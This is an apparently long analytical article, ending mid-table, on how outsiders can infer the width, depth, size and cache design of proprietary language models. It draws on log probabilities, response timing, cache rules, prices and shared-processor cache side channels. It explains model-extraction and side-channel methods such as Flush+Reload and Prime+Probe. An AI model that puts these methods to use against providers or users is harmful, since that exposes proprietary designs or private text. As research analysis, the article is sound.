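The median budget is roughly 10 billion requests of 40 tokens each. *Log Probability Tracking of LLM APIs* (Chauvin, Le Merrer and colleagues, 2025) lists OpenAI's GPT-4.1 at $3 per million input tokens and $12 per million output tokens, so the requests would cost about $1.3 million. Most of the tokens belong to a system prompt, a set of standing instructions that precedes each request, so a customer who could leave it out would pay much less. At 1,000 requests per second, sending them all would still take almost four months.

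Commercial services would also add noise. Ellis and colleagues collected their log probabilities from models on their own hardware, where nothing else changed. When Chauvin and colleagues repeatedly sent GPT-4.1 the prompt "x", the log probabilities fluctuated, which they attributed to batching and differences between machines. They also monitored 189 endpoints, each a particular model at a particular provider, and detected 37 likely changes, slightly less than one per endpoint per year. If a provider changed the model halfway through a four-month measurement, the data would mix the outputs of two different models.

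### Which services still return log probabilities

The method requires log probabilities, which many services don't return. In 2025, Chauvin and colleagues sent a request to every endpoint on OpenRouter, a gateway to more than 60 providers. Of the 710 endpoints that responded, 164 (23%) returned log probabilities. These included all of xAI's available models and OpenAI's GPT-4.1 series, as well as many open models, whose widths are already public.

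OpenAI has since restricted the log probability and temperature settings on its strongest models. According to OpenAI's *Using GPT-6*, developers must remove both settings from a request unless they set the model's reasoning effort to "none". GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.1 Sol don't offer that option, so NightVision can't work on them. GPT-6.1 Terra, GPT-6 Sol and GPT-6 Luna do, so they remain possible targets. The guide doesn't cover the newer GPT-6.2 Astra.

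Google appears to be moving in the same direction. Google's *Unlock Gemini's reasoning* describes a setting on Vertex AI, its cloud platform, that returns the log probability of the chosen token and of up to 20 alternatives. But in *Missing logprobs support in the newest Gemini models*, a thread on Google's developer forum, the customer J_Kvt reports that the setting works with Gemini 2.5 Flash but not with Gemini 3.1 Pro or 3.6 Flash. In another thread, *Were Logprobs disabled for Gemini 3/3.1 in Vertex API?*, a customer reports using log probabilities with Gemini 3 Pro and 3.1 Pro until the service began to reject the requests. These individual reports don't establish whether Google has removed the feature permanently.

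Where log probabilities remain available, they can reveal the number format of a model's logits as well as its width. Zhang, Rando and colleagues needed only one request to identify the format in *Extracting Model Precision from 20 Logprobs*. Each log probability is a logit minus a shared constant, so they searched for a constant that would turn all 20 values back into numbers the format can represent. They found that GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 used 32-bit logits, while GPT-4o and GPT-4.1 used a 16-bit format. But a service can store its KV cache in a different format from its logits, so this doesn't settle the bytes per number in the cache-size formula.

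## What response times reveal about attention, depth and size

Customers can still time responses even if a provider stops returning log probabilities. On long prompts, prefill is most of the time to first token (TTFT), and how prefill time grows with prompt length depends on the model's attention mechanism. In 2026 Epoch AI used this relationship to compare OpenAI's models with Anthropic's. NightVision, which estimates width from single log probabilities, uses it in its second phase to estimate depth and size.

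### How prefill time grows with prompt length

Part of the work in prefill is multiplying by learned matrices, both for attention and in a feed-forward part that processes each token separately. Every token requires the same amount of this work, so doubling the number of tokens doubles it.

Full attention also compares each token with all earlier tokens, so doubling the prompt's length roughly quadruples the number of comparisons. *Context Parallelism for Scalable Million-Token Inference* (2024) puts the attention work in one layer at 4 × T² × D operations for a prompt of T tokens and a model of width D.

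On short prompts the squared term hardly matters. Li, Yang and colleagues (2025), in *Optimizing Long-context LLM Serving via Fine-grained Sequence Parallelism*, timed prefill for Llama 3 8B, which uses full attention, on a single Nvidia A100:

| Prompt length (tokens) | Prefill time |
|---|---|
| 4K | 0.28 s |
| 8K | 0.57 s |
| 16K | 1.29 s |
| 32K | 3.22 s |
| 64K | 9.05 s |
| 128K | 29.20 s |

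Going from 4K to 8K tokens doubled the time, while going from 64K to 128K more than tripled it.

Other designs reduce the work that grows with the square of the prompt length. The recurrent layers in hybrid models, also called linear attention, do a fixed amount of work for each token, so their total work grows linearly with prompt length. The same is true of sliding-window attention, in which each token attends only to a fixed number of recent tokens. In sparse attention, each token attends to a selection of tokens from the whole prompt, which leaves a smaller squared term. Kimi K3 and Qwen3.5 have three linear-attention layers for every full-attention layer, which Epoch AI points out cuts the squared term to a quarter.

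A model probably does a lot of full attention if its time to first token (TTFT) rises more and more steeply as prompts get longer, and may do little if TTFT rises at a steady rate.

### Epoch AI's measurements

Epoch AI timed two OpenAI models, GPT-5.6 Terra and Sol, and two Anthropic models, Claude Sonnet 5 and Opus 5, after noticing that OpenAI charges more per token for very long prompts and Anthropic does not. The prompts contained between 50,000 and 900,000 tokens of text from Project Gutenberg, a library of free books, and ended with an instruction to answer only "OK". Epoch turned reasoning off and waited for each response before sending the next request. It sent one request at every length in each round and shuffled the order so that a slow spell would not affect only the long prompts.

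They then fitted a curve to each model's timings, with x as the prompt length in millions of tokens:

**TTFT = α + βx + γx²**

Here α is the fixed delay in seconds, β measures the linear growth, and γ measures the upward bend.

| Model | Lengths tested | Requests | β | γ | 95% interval for γ |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Terra | 9 | 72 | 5.54 | 8.03 | 6.82 to 9.12 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 6 | 30 | 11.57 | 10.42 | 8.97 to 13.04 |
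| Claude Sonnet 5 | 8 | 112 | 13.12 | −0.21 | −1.22 to 1.29 |
| Claude Opus 5 | 8 | 48 | 20.36 | 1.58 | −6.30 to 9.70 |

The slope of the curve at length x is β + 2γx. For Terra at 100,000 tokens, this is 5.543 + 2 × 8.027 × 0.1 = 7.148 seconds per million tokens, so another 10,000 tokens add 0.071 seconds. At one million tokens, slightly beyond the longest prompt in Terra's test, the slope is 21.597, and another 10,000 tokens add 0.216 seconds. For Sonnet 5, another 10,000 tokens add about 0.129 seconds at either length.

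A queue on a busy service can add seconds to a response, but nothing makes a response arrive early, so a few slow responses to long prompts could create a false bend. To check for this, Epoch AI fitted the curve under three assumptions about noise. The main fit, a Student-t regression, gives extreme timings little weight. A stochastic-frontier regression assumes that every request is delayed to some extent, and a "spike-plus-contention" model assumes that only some are. The last two gave Terra intervals of 6.65 to 8.55 and 6.27 to 8.85, close to the one in the table. For Sonnet 5 they gave 0 to 0.93 and 0 to 1.03, with negative values ruled out in advance.

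The difference between Terra and Sonnet 5 is large. Sonnet 5 takes 12 seconds on a 900,000-token prompt, and the squared term would account for only about one of those seconds even if γ were 1.29, the top of its interval. With Terra's γ, it would account for 6.5 seconds.

The timings for Opus 5 were so noisy that the interval for γ includes both zero and Terra's value of 8.03. The estimate also changes sign, from 1.58 to −0.22, if the fit omits the adjustment for differences between rounds. The study's main text groups Opus 5 with Sonnet 5 as nearly linear, but the appendix more accurately describes the Opus result as inconclusive.

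Epoch AI later added three newer OpenAI models. GPT-6 Astra had a γ of 11.63 (interval 8.62 to 16.24), GPT-6 Sol had 11.70, and GPT-6.1 Sol had only 4.77. GPT-6.1 Sol was slower than GPT-6 Sol at 50,000 tokens (2.34 seconds against 1.32) but faster at 850,000 (15.14 against 17.43). Between the two Sol models, γ fell by 59%, while β, calculated from these figures, rose from about 9.6 to 11.7. Faster chips alone would have lowered both, so OpenAI probably changed either the model's attention or the way it serves long prompts.

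### What the cached prefix did

The study did not try to measure the time that a cache hit saves. It used the cache to make the other timings steadier.

Every prompt for a given model began with the same stretch of about 2,050 tokens, which the testers had already stored in the provider's cache. A random 16-digit number came next, so nothing after it could match an earlier request. According to the usage data, each request reused exactly the shared stretch. The model therefore had to run prefill on the rest, which ranged from about 48,000 to 898,000 tokens.

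Claude's timings varied widely without caching. With the cached prefix, the typical deviation from the median for Sonnet 5 fell from 0.318 to 0.136 seconds at 100,000 tokens, and from 0.352 to 0.107 seconds at 250,000. Skipping 2% of the prefill work can't explain a drop that large.

Epoch AI suggests that the prefix made routing more stable, perhaps by sending all the requests to one data centre or group of machines, but did not test this. OpenAI's service works roughly this way. According to OpenAI's *Prompt Caching 201*, a hit requires two requests to land on the same machine, and developers can attach a key that makes this more likely. Microsoft's documentation for the OpenAI models it hosts adds that when requests with the same prefix and key exceed about 15 per minute, some go to other machines. The requests to Terra went out every four seconds, or 15 per minute, right at that limit.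 But the reported improvement was for Sonnet 5, and none of this documentation describes Anthropic's routing.

### Could the serving system produce the same curves?

Many common sources of variation in response time can't create or hide a bend. A fixed network delay only raises α, and chips that are twice as fast halve both β and γ, so the curve remains curved. The serious alternative explanations are factors that change with prompt length, such as which machines handle a request or how many work on it.

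Such differences could easily occur at Anthropic. The company runs Claude on Amazon's Trainium chips, Nvidia GPUs and Google's TPUs, according to a statement quoted by InfoQ (2025). Anthropic's *A postmortem of three recent issues* describes a bug in August 2025 that sent some Sonnet 4 requests to servers configured for a coming context window of one million tokens, so the company had separate servers for long prompts at that time. If it still does, a prompt of 100,000 tokens and one of 900,000 may run on different equipment.

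A provider can also use more chips for longer prompts. Li and colleagues repeated their timings of Llama 3 8B with the prompt split across several GPUs. Prefill took 0.69 seconds for 16K tokens on 2 GPUs, 0.92 for 32K on 4, 1.37 for 64K on 8, and 2.31 for 128K on 16. The time grew almost exactly linearly, by about 0.23 seconds for every extra 16K tokens. An outsider who saw only these times would wrongly conclude that Llama 3 8B does little full attention.

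Splitting prompts this way is practical. *ConfluxServe* (2026) reports that Qwen3-14B kept 93% of the ideal speed-up when eight GPUs shared the tokens of a long prompt. But splitting would explain Sonnet 5's response times only if Anthropic used roughly 18 times as many chips for a 900,000-token prompt as for a 50,000-token one, and raised the number smoothly enough that the times for eight prompt lengths still fell on a line. That seems less likely than a model with little full attention, but the timings don't rule it out.

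Pipeline parallelism, in which each machine handles some of the layers and passes its results on, is a weaker alternative explanation. *Benchmarking LLM Inference on Desktop-Scale NVIDIA Grace Blackwell Clusters* (2026) gives a formula for two machines. A prompt split into k chunks ideally takes (k + 1)/(2k) of the time it takes on one machine. With chunks of 2,048 tokens, that is 100% for a one-chunk prompt, 62.5% for a four-chunk prompt and about 52% for a 50,000-token prompt. The fraction cannot fall below 50%, so pipeline parallelism distorts the timings of short prompts but barely affects those in the range that Epoch AI measured.

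The bend in OpenAI's curves could also have other explanations. For example, long prompts may wait longer for free memory, and a delay that grows with length looks the same as slower prefill. Terra's tested lengths included 250,000 and 275,000 tokens, which fall on either side of OpenAI's price threshold, but a single curve covered both. If OpenAI moves requests above the threshold to other servers, that change could account for part of the fitted curvature.

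Even if attention causes the whole bend, the size of the bend doesn't show how many layers use full attention. For Terra, the linear and squared terms are equal at β/γ, or about 690,000 tokens. For Llama 3 8B on one GPU, the times in the table above put that point at roughly 50,000 tokens. *Context Parallelism for Scalable Million-Token Inference* reports that Llama 3 405B, which also uses full attention, took 3.8 seconds for 128K tokens and 77 seconds for one million on 128 GPUs. Those times put the point at around 450,000 tokens, nine times as high as for the 8B model. Terra could therefore be a large model with full attention throughout or a smaller one that mixes in layers that need less computation.

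The measurements of Sonnet 5 are consistent with a model that does much less full attention than Terra. They don't show that it has such a design, and they can't distinguish between linear, sparse and sliding-window attention. No one has checked the result against the real architecture.

### Solving for depth

NightVision starts from the same squared term and tries to get a number of layers out of it. Ellis and colleagues model prefill time as:

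**T ≈ β × L × ℓ² × d + α**

L is the depth, ℓ the prompt length and d the width. This β is not the one in the previous formula. It stands for the speed of the hardware and software, and the tester finds it by timing open models whose depth and width are public. For a secret model, the tester times prompts of several lengths, plots the times against ℓ², and measures the slope s of the line. The depth is then:

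**L ≈ s / (β × d)**

The width d comes from the first phase. If it is 23% too high, the estimated depth is 1/1.23 = 0.81 of its true value, or 19% too low, so a model with 32 layers would appear to have 26. Underestimating the width by 23% causes a larger error, making the depth 30% too high. For Llama 3.1 8B, the first phase could not detect widths above 3,077, and the true width is 4,096, so the formula would give at least 43 layers instead of 32.

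Ellis and colleagues timed each model on a single GPU. They asked for one token of output, repeated each prompt length 100 times after three warm-up requests, and subtracted the time for a one-token prompt to remove fixed delays. They budgeted 10 million tokens for this phase, a tiny fraction of the number needed to estimate the width. Using more tokens on large models hardly improved the estimates, so random noise isn't the main source of error.

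A more likely source is the formula itself, which omits the linear term. The paper's rule for choosing prompt lengths gives a maximum of about 32,000 tokens for Llama 3.1 8B. When Li and colleagues doubled the prompt for Llama 3 8B from 16K to 32K tokens, prefill took 2.5 times as long. If the time grew only with the square of the prompt length, it would have quadrupled, so much of the work at these lengths was still linear. Calibration can compensate for the missing term only if the secret model has about the same proportions as the reference models.

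The formula fails for hybrid models because only their full-attention layers add to the squared term. Ellis and colleagues found that the Qwen3.5 family needed a separate slope. A tester who didn't know a model was a hybrid would badly underestimate its depth. For Sonnet 5, whose γ is close to zero, the formula would give a depth of about zero layers.

### From depth to size

With estimates of width and depth, a tester can add up the weights that a typical model of those dimensions would have:

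**P ≈ 2 × V × d + L × (2 + 2g + 3f) × d²**

V is the vocabulary size, g is the number of key-value heads divided by the number of query heads, and f is the width of the feed-forward part divided by d. The first term is the number of weights in the matrices that turn tokens into vectors and vectors into logits. The second is the number of weights in the layers. The full formula also includes normalisation weights, which are too few to matter.

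For Llama 3.1 8B, g is 1/4 and f is 3.5, so the bracket equals 13. The first term is 2 × 128,256 × 4,096, or 1.05 billion, and the second is 32 × 13 × 4,096², or 6.98 billion. They add up to 8.03 billion, which is the model's actual parameter count.

An error in the width partly cancels in the size estimate, because the timing determines the product of depth and width. If the width estimate is 23% too high, the depth estimate is 19% too low, and the size estimate is 23% too high, at about 9.9 billion weights.

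The ratios g and f are a bigger problem. In their tests, Ellis and colleagues used each model's actual ratios where they had them and those of Llama 3 8B otherwise, but outsiders can't look up the ratios of a secret model. For Qwen3-30B-A3B, a mixture-of-experts model, the Llama ratios give 3.2 billion weights even with the exact width and depth. That is close to the 3.4 billion weights the model uses for each token but far below its total of 30.5 billion.

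### How large the errors are

The paper reports several average errors, which describe different groups of models and different starting information:

| Models | Width used | Error in depth | Error in size |
|---|---|---|---|
| More than 3 billion weights (abstract) | True width | about 53% | about 53% |
| 4 billion (dense) to 30 billion (mixture of experts), in the budget results | Estimated, about 40% off | about 25% | about 65% |
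| Fewer than 3 billion weights | True or estimated | often over 100% | often over 100% |

Two Granite models with large errors raise the average in any group that includes them, so the averages don't show that a less accurate width gives a more accurate depth. These two models can take only 4,096 tokens, too few for the squared term to show. Some individual results were much better. The errors in depth and size were 16% and 14% for Qwen2.5-7B, and 20% and 18% for OLMo-3-7B.

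A tougher comparison for timing is a fixed guess of 32 layers, which would have been off by 17% on average for the paper's 19 test models with more than three billion weights. Most open models of this size have similar depths, and none of those tested has more than 48 layers. The tests therefore don't show that timing is more accurate than a sensible guess. It might be for a much deeper model, such as Llama 3 405B, which has 126 layers, but the study included none.

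### Calibrating on someone else's machines

The researchers measured all of these errors on servers they controlled. On a commercial service, the tester doesn't know β, because the provider doesn't say what chips it uses or how many work on each request. *Context Parallelism for Scalable Million-Token Inference* found that doubling the number of machines halved the prefill time for long prompts. A tester who didn't know about such a doubling would halve the estimated depth.

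Ellis and colleagues partly solve this problem by timing a set of models on both the reference and target platforms, then using the ratio of the slopes to correct β. This kept the average error at about 50% between two types of Nvidia GPU, the H200 and the A100. But the tester needs other models that run on the target's equipment, which might be available if a cloud company hosts open models beside the secret one, but not if a developer serves only its own secret models. Even a shared cloud may assign more chips to one model than to another.

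Batching adds another unknown because the researchers sent their requests one at a time, while a commercial server handles many customers' requests together, in batches whose size changes from moment to moment. Repeating the measurement averages out some of this variation, but it can't remove a slowdown that is always there.

Timing the generation stage instead has the same problem. In the model set out in *Inference Economics of Language Models* (Erdil, 2025), the time per output token depends on the number of weights per GPU and on a communication delay in every layer, so doubling both the weights and the GPUs leaves the time to read the weights unchanged. In the 2024 figures that Erdil cites, the fastest service on Nvidia chips produced about 400 tokens per second with Llama 3 8B and 150 with Llama 3 70B. The larger model has nearly nine times as many weights but took less than three times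 as long per token.

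## What cache rules, usage counts and prices reveal

An observer can learn some facts about a service's cache without timing its responses. Customers pay different rates for cached and uncached tokens, so providers publish how long a prompt must be before they cache it, where reuse can stop, how long an entry lasts, and what it costs to write and read. Each response also includes a count of the prompt tokens that came from the cache. These figures are free and mostly exact, but a provider may have chosen them for reasons unrelated to the model.

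### Cached-token counts

OpenAI, Anthropic and Google all return cached-token counts, so the changed-ending test for whether a model is decoder-only takes two requests instead of hundreds of timed ones.

However, the cached-token count is a billing figure. OpenAI warns that a cache entry's minimum lifetime determines which tokens get the lower price but doesn't guarantee that the model reuses stored keys and values. A response could therefore report 4,000 cached tokens even though the model processed them again.

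Usage counts can also omit tokens that are already stored. Suppose OpenAI has stored a customer's first 2,000 tokens with a 30-minute lifetime, and the next request asks it to keep 5,000 tokens, including those 2,000, for 12 hours. OpenAI bills all 5,000 as a new write and reports none as cached. A careful tester would keep the lifetime the same in every request and time a few responses to confirm that the reuse is real.

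### Where reuse can stop

For GPT-5.5, OpenAI places reuse points every 2,048 tokens, counting from the start of a hidden system message that it puts before the customer's text. OpenAI leaves the hidden message out of the reported count and rounds the count down to a multiple of 128.

Suppose the hidden message has 300 tokens and two prompts share their first 4,750 visible tokens. The shared part is then 5,050 tokens long, so the last usable reuse point is at 4,096. Subtracting the 300 hidden tokens leaves 3,796, and the response reports 3,712. A customer who sees 3,712 can infer that the hidden message has between 257 and 384 tokens, or some multiple of 2,048 more. This small leak concerns OpenAI's instructions, not the model's layers.

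Steps of 2,048 tokens would also fit a hybrid model with widely spaced checkpoints, but a service with an attention-only model could choose the same spacing to have fewer entries to search. OpenAI does not explain why it uses this spacing.

From GPT-5.6 onward, the count is exact, and reuse points fall at the ends of messages or wherever the customer marks them. This precision doesn't help a tester much, because the boundaries now depend on how the customer divides the prompt. These boundaries can also hide reuse that the model would allow. If two requests share a long developer message but have different user messages, and neither marks the end of the shared part, the second request gets no cache hit.

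DeepSeek has linked its cache rules to its model's design. When it introduced disk caching, DeepSeek (2024) stored prompts in units of 64 tokens and said its compressed form of attention made the KV cache small enough for cheap disks. According to DeepSeek's *Context Caching*, the rules have since changed "due to the Sliding Window Attention mechanism". Each stored prefix is now a complete unit, and a later request has to match all of it to reuse it.

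The service can discard keys and values once they fall outside the window, so to resume after token 4,750, it needs the keys and values from the window that ended there. If it saved only those from the window that ended at token 5,000, it has to process some of the prompt again.

An outsider who noticed the new rule might have guessed that DeepSeek had changed its attention mechanism, but Anthropic has a similar rule for a different reason. Anthropic stores one entry at each point the customer marks and identifies it by a hash, a short code computed from everything up to that point. A later request can hit only an entry whose hash matches exactly. The search also covers only 20 positions, so in one of Anthropic's examples a conversation of 35 blocks misses an entry stored at block 15. That miss reveals nothing about the model, since the entry is still there and the search just didn't reach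 it.

### Minimum lengths

Anthropic's minimum cacheable length varies by model:

| Minimum | Claude models |
|---|---|
| 512 tokens | Fable 5.2, Opus 5.5, Opus 5, Sonnet 5.5, Haiku 5.5 |
| 1,024 tokens | Opus 4.8, Sonnet 5 |
| 2,048 tokens | Opus 4.7, Mythos Preview |
| 4,096 tokens | Opus 4.6, Haiku 4.5 |

The minimum prompt length for caching is weak evidence of a model's cache size. A high minimum may indicate a large cache, because a large entry is worth storing only if it saves a lot of computation. If so, Opus's cache shrank with each release from 4.6 to 5, as its minimum fell. But better serving software would also lower the minimum, and Fable 5.2 and Haiku 5.5 share a 512-token minimum even though their input prices differ by a factor of 80.

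The minimum number of tokens required for caching is a poor guide to architecture. Google has changed it for models that kept their names. Google's *Gemini 2.5 Models now support implicit caching* announced minimums of 1,024 tokens for Gemini 2.5 Flash and 2,048 for 2.5 Pro. A later version of Google's *Context caching* listed 4,096 for Pro, and Google now lists 2,048 for both. For OpenAI's models before GPT-5.6, the minimum also depends on request settings such as tools and reasoning effort.

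### From a price step to bytes per token

Reiner Pope, who runs the chip start-up MatX and previously worked on Google's TPU chips, has tried to infer a model's architecture from public prices. In April 2026, in Dwarkesh Podcast's *The math behind how LLMs are trained and served*, he used a price increase for long prompts to estimate the size of a Gemini model's KV cache.

The model was Gemini 3.1. For prompts above 200,000 tokens, Google raises the price of Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview from $2 to $4 per million input tokens, and from $12 to $18 per million output tokens. Pope's explanation starts with the two things a chip does to generate one more token for each request in a batch:

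**compute time = B × N / F**

**memory time = (W + B × L × b) / M**

B is the number of requests in the batch, N the number of weights the model uses for each token, and F the number of multiplications the chip can do per second. W is the size of all the weights in bytes, L the length of each request's context, b the KV cache in bytes per token, and M the number of bytes the chip can read per second. The chip computes and reads at the same time, so the slower of the two determines the total time.

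With short contexts, the chip spends longer computing than reading the KV cache, so the cost of a token hardly depends on the context length L. As the context grows, the chip reads more of the cache for every new token. Beyond some length, reading takes longer than computing, and the cost starts to rise. A provider that wants to make money at every length might raise its price near that point.

Pope assumed that the crossover was at 200,000 tokens and that the batch was large enough to make each request's share of W negligible. Setting the two times equal then makes B cancel out:

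**b = (M / F) × (N / L) = (1/300) × (100 billion / 200,000) ≈ 1,667 bytes**

The 300 is Pope's rule of thumb for the ratio of computing speed to memory speed on recent chips. The 100 billion is a guess at the number of weights Gemini uses per token. The result changes in direct proportion to these inputs:

| Change to the assumptions | Bytes per token |
|---|---|
| None | 1,667 |
| 50 billion weights per token | 833 |
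| 300 billion weights per token | 5,000 |
| Crossover at 100,000 tokens | 3,333 |
| Ratio of 600 | 833 |

A ratio of about 600 is also realistic if Google's chips do 4-bit arithmetic. Pope got 300 by counting 4-bit multiplications and then halving the result, because a 4-bit weight takes up half a byte. The halving is right for comparing computation with reading the weights, but this formula needs multiplications per byte, without the halving.

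Combining the changes widens the range further. With 50 billion weights and a ratio of 600, the estimate is 417 bytes. With 300 billion weights and a crossover at 100,000 tokens, it is 10,000 bytes.

Pope called the estimate plausible, "if maybe a little bit small". It is about 1/34 of the figure for Qwen2.5-7B, but some recent designs come much closer to it. According to *DeepSeek-V4* (2026), the model's KV cache at a context of one million tokens is about 2% of the size of a common arrangement with 8 key-value heads, a head dimension of 128 and 2-byte numbers. That arrangement uses 4,096 bytes per token in each layer, so 2% would be about 4,900 bytes per token in a 60-layer model.

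### Many designs, one cache size

Even an exact figure for bytes per token would leave the architecture open, since it gives only the product of the factors in the cache-size formula. Here are two designs that both need 2,048 bytes, close enough to Pope's estimate to count as a match:

| | Shared cache | Separate caches |
|---|---|---|
| Layers that store their own keys and values | 1 | 8 |
| Key-value heads | 8 | 1 |
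| Head dimension | 128 | 128 |
| Bytes per number | 1 | 1 |
| Bytes per token | 2,048 | 2,048 |

Pope proposed the shared design, in which all the full-attention layers use one set of keys and values, and cited Character.AI and Google's open Gemma models as examples of sharing across layers. He mentioned fewer heads with more layers as an alternative. With the shared design, the model could have 30 layers or 120 without changing the figure. The other design could be a hybrid in which only eight layers use full attention.

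Pope's formula measures how much of the cache the chip reads for each new token. A model with sparse attention that reads only a tenth of its stored tokens at each step could therefore cost the same to run as a model that reads all of a cache one-tenth the size.

A larger model can have a smaller cache. *DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash* (2026) describes a model that is considerably larger than its predecessor, V4-Flash, but needs only about a quarter of the KV cache storage while running. Much of the saving comes from layers that reuse the keys and values of earlier layers. The part of the cache that DeepSeek keeps for later requests shrank even more, to about an eighth of its previous size. The price of generating text and the price of storing a prompt can therefore depend on different cache sizes, even for the same model.

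### How closely prices follow costs

Pope argued that providers have to price close to their costs, because a competitor could otherwise undercut them. The published prices don't fit his argument well.

Surcharges for long prompts probably don't precisely reflect each model's costs. According to OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra*, prompts above 272,000 tokens cost twice as much for input and 1.5 times as much for output. OpenAI applies the same multipliers to GPT-6 Sol and GPT-6 Luna, although Astra's base price is 100 times Luna's, and Google applies them to Gemini 3.1 Pro. It is very unlikely that costs rise by exactly the same proportions for four models from two companies.

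The argument doesn't explain the higher input price either. Pope says that computation limits the speed of prefill, whereas the crossover depends on reading the KV cache during generation. He also leaves out attention's computation, which he expects to matter only at millions of tokens. However, Epoch AI's timings of OpenAI's models curve upward well before that. Anthropic also charges five times as much for everything on Claude Haiku 5.5 once a prompt exceeds 100,000 tokens, a far bigger jump than a gradually rising cost would justify.

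Cache-read prices look more promising at first. Processing a token again costs computing time that grows with the number of weights it uses, while a hit mostly costs the time to move its keys and values. A low read price relative to the input price might therefore mean that the cache is small for the size of the model. Anthropic's prices per million tokens are:

| Claude model | Input | Cache read | Read ÷ input |
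|---|---|---|---|
| Fable 5.2 | $8.00 | $0.20 | 0.025 |
| Opus 5.5 | $4.00 | $0.20 | 0.05 |
| Sonnet 5.5 | $2.00 | $0.10 | 0.05 |
| Haiku 5.5, up to 100,000 tokens | $0.10 | $0.01 | 0.1 |

The ratios in the table look more like a shared pricing convention than a measurement of anyone's costs. They are round numbers, and OpenAI also uses 0.1 for most of its recent models and 0.05 for four of them. Both companies charge 1.25 times the input price to write a cache entry with the shortest lifetime. The table is therefore weak evidence that Fable and Opus have equally large caches per token, as a literal reading would imply.

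Google's storage fee seems the most direct signal of cache size, since Google charges it for each hour that a customer keeps tokens in an explicit cache. However, the ratio between two models' fees is not a reliable measure of their relative cache sizes, because Google can change its prices without changing either architecture. The fee is $4.50 per million tokens per hour for Gemini 3.1 Pro and $0.50 for Gemini 3.8 Flash, a ratio of nine. On 1 January 2027, Google will double the Flash fee to $1.00, along with the model's other token prices, and the ratio will fall to 4.5.

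Pope also reasoned that if output costs five times as much as input, memory must be limiting generation. According to the flashcards that Dwarkesh Podcast published with the episode, the chips use about a fifth as much of their computing capacity during generation as during prefill. This may be roughly right for the industry, but the price ratio is exactly five for all three GPT-6 models and all four Claude models in the table, so it doesn't distinguish these models.

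### Lifetimes and storage

Anthropic offers cache lifetimes of five minutes and one hour, and charges more to write to the one-hour cache. Pope inferred from these lifetimes that the five-minute entries are probably stored on flash and the one-hour entries on spinning disk. In his model, a storage device suits a cache entry if reading the whole device once takes about as long as the entry has to last. A full read takes about 15 milliseconds for the fast memory attached to a GPU (288 gigabytes at 20 terabytes per second), perhaps a minute for flash and about an hour for a spinning disk.

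Anthropic contradicts this in its documentation, saying that it holds cached keys and values "in memory only". Customers may also prefer a cache lifetime that suits a conversation or a working day, which is how OpenAI presents its choice between 30 minutes and 12 hours.

### Which signals constrain the architecture

Few of the published figures narrow down a model's design without help from timings or from the provider's own explanation:

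| Signal | What an outsider can conclude |
|---|---|
| Cached tokens after a changed ending, with a matching speed-up | Constrains the architecture: the model can process early tokens without seeing later ones |
| A matching rule that the provider attributes to its attention | Constrains the architecture, as with DeepSeek's sliding windows |
| Spacing of reuse points | Describes the serving system, with a weak hint of recurrent or sliding-window layers |
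| Minimum length, lifetime and search limits | Describe the serving system |
| Price step for long prompts | Nothing firm: a rough guess at bytes per token if all of Pope's assumptions hold |
| Prices for reading, writing and storage | Nothing firm |

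## How shared processor caches reveal layer dimensions

A program running on the same chip as a model can follow the model's computation layer by layer, because the two compete for space in the same processor cache. Prices and usage counts reveal almost nothing about individual layers. In 2018 researchers used the shared cache to work out most of the layer sizes in two well-known image-recognition networks. Doing the same to large language models is much harder, and recent cache attacks on them mostly try to recover users' text.

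### How one program detects another's memory use

Researchers have two main ways of turning the speed of reads from a shared cache into a record of another program's activity.

Flush+Reload works when both programs share one physical copy of code or data, typically a software library that the operating system loads once for all programs. The observer removes one line of the library from the cache, waits briefly and reads it again. If the read is fast, the other program used the line in the meantime, which brought it back into the cache. Each line holds a known piece of code, so the observer learns which function the other program ran, and when.

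Prime+Probe works without a shared copy. The hardware divides the cache into sets, each with room for a few lines, and assigns every memory address to one set. The observer fills a set with its own data, waits, and then times reading it back. Here a slow read indicates activity, because other data has pushed out some of the observer's. This is less precise than Flush+Reload, because the observer learns that something used the set, but not which address it read or which program was responsible.

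### Cache Telepathy: from block counts to layer sizes

Yan, Fletcher and Torrellas (2018), in *Cache Telepathy*, applied both techniques to neural networks running on an ordinary CPU. Such networks spend most of their time multiplying matrices, which are often too large for the cache. Numerical libraries therefore cut the matrices into blocks that fit and process one block after another. The block sizes in OpenBLAS, a popular open-source library, are constants that anyone can look up. Someone who counts the blocks can estimate the size of the matrix:

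**number of blocks = matrix dimension ÷ block size, rounded up**

In a fully connected layer, every output number is a weighted sum of all the input numbers. The layer's weight matrix has one row for each input and one column for each output, so its dimensions are the layer's input and output widths. Transformers use such layers in their feed-forward part.

Suppose the layer has 4,096 inputs and the library uses blocks of 320 rows, a number chosen only for this example. Dividing 4,096 by 320 gives 12.8, so the library needs 13 blocks. An observer who counts 13 blocks knows that the layer has between 3,841 and 4,160 inputs.

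The timing of the last blocks narrows this down. OpenBLAS avoids leaving a small block at the end by splitting the remainder into two equal blocks. In the example, 11 full blocks cover 3,520 rows and the last two cover 288 each, which is 90% of a full block. If they also take 90% as long, the observer can calculate:

**dimension = (13 − 2) × 320 + 2 × 0.9 × 320 = 4,096**

An observer who measured the ratio as 0.92 would get 4,109. Yan and colleagues assumed that the widths of fully connected layers are powers of two between 256 and 8,192, so they would still have arrived at 4,096. Under that assumption, the count of 13 alone would have been enough.

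An attacker can apply the same reasoning to the matrix's columns to find the number of outputs, and can count the multiplications in one run to find the number of fully connected layers. Most software also computes convolutional layers, which slide small filters across an image, as matrix multiplications. The attacker can use those matrices to find the number of filters and the size of each.

The method gives only a range when a dimension is smaller than two blocks. For one layer of ResNet-50, an image-recognition network, the true value was 784 and the measured range was 524 to 1,536. Yan and colleagues then used consistency rules to eliminate candidates. For example, a filter's width must be a whole number, and the output of one layer must fit the input of the next.

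### How much the search shrank

In the best-known result, the attack on OpenBLAS reduced the number of candidate architectures for VGG-16, an image-recognition network with 13 convolutional and 3 fully connected layers, from more than 10³⁵ to 16. Yan and colleagues calculated the starting number by allowing 32 possible numbers of filters and 11 filter sizes for each convolutional layer (352 combinations), and six possible widths for each fully connected layer.

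The starting number of candidate architectures depends heavily on which layers are counted. In the version published at the USENIX Security conference in 2020, Yan and colleagues counted only five distinct layers of VGG-16, since the others repeat them. This lowers the starting number to 352⁵, or about 5.4 × 10¹², but the attack still leaves 16 candidates. The attack provides at least 112 bits of information by the first count and at least 38 by the second. Both counts assume that the observer already knows the number and types of layers.

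The 2020 version also compares the two techniques on a second library, Intel's MKL:

| Library and technique | Candidates left for VGG-16 | Candidates left for ResNet-50 |
|---|---|---|
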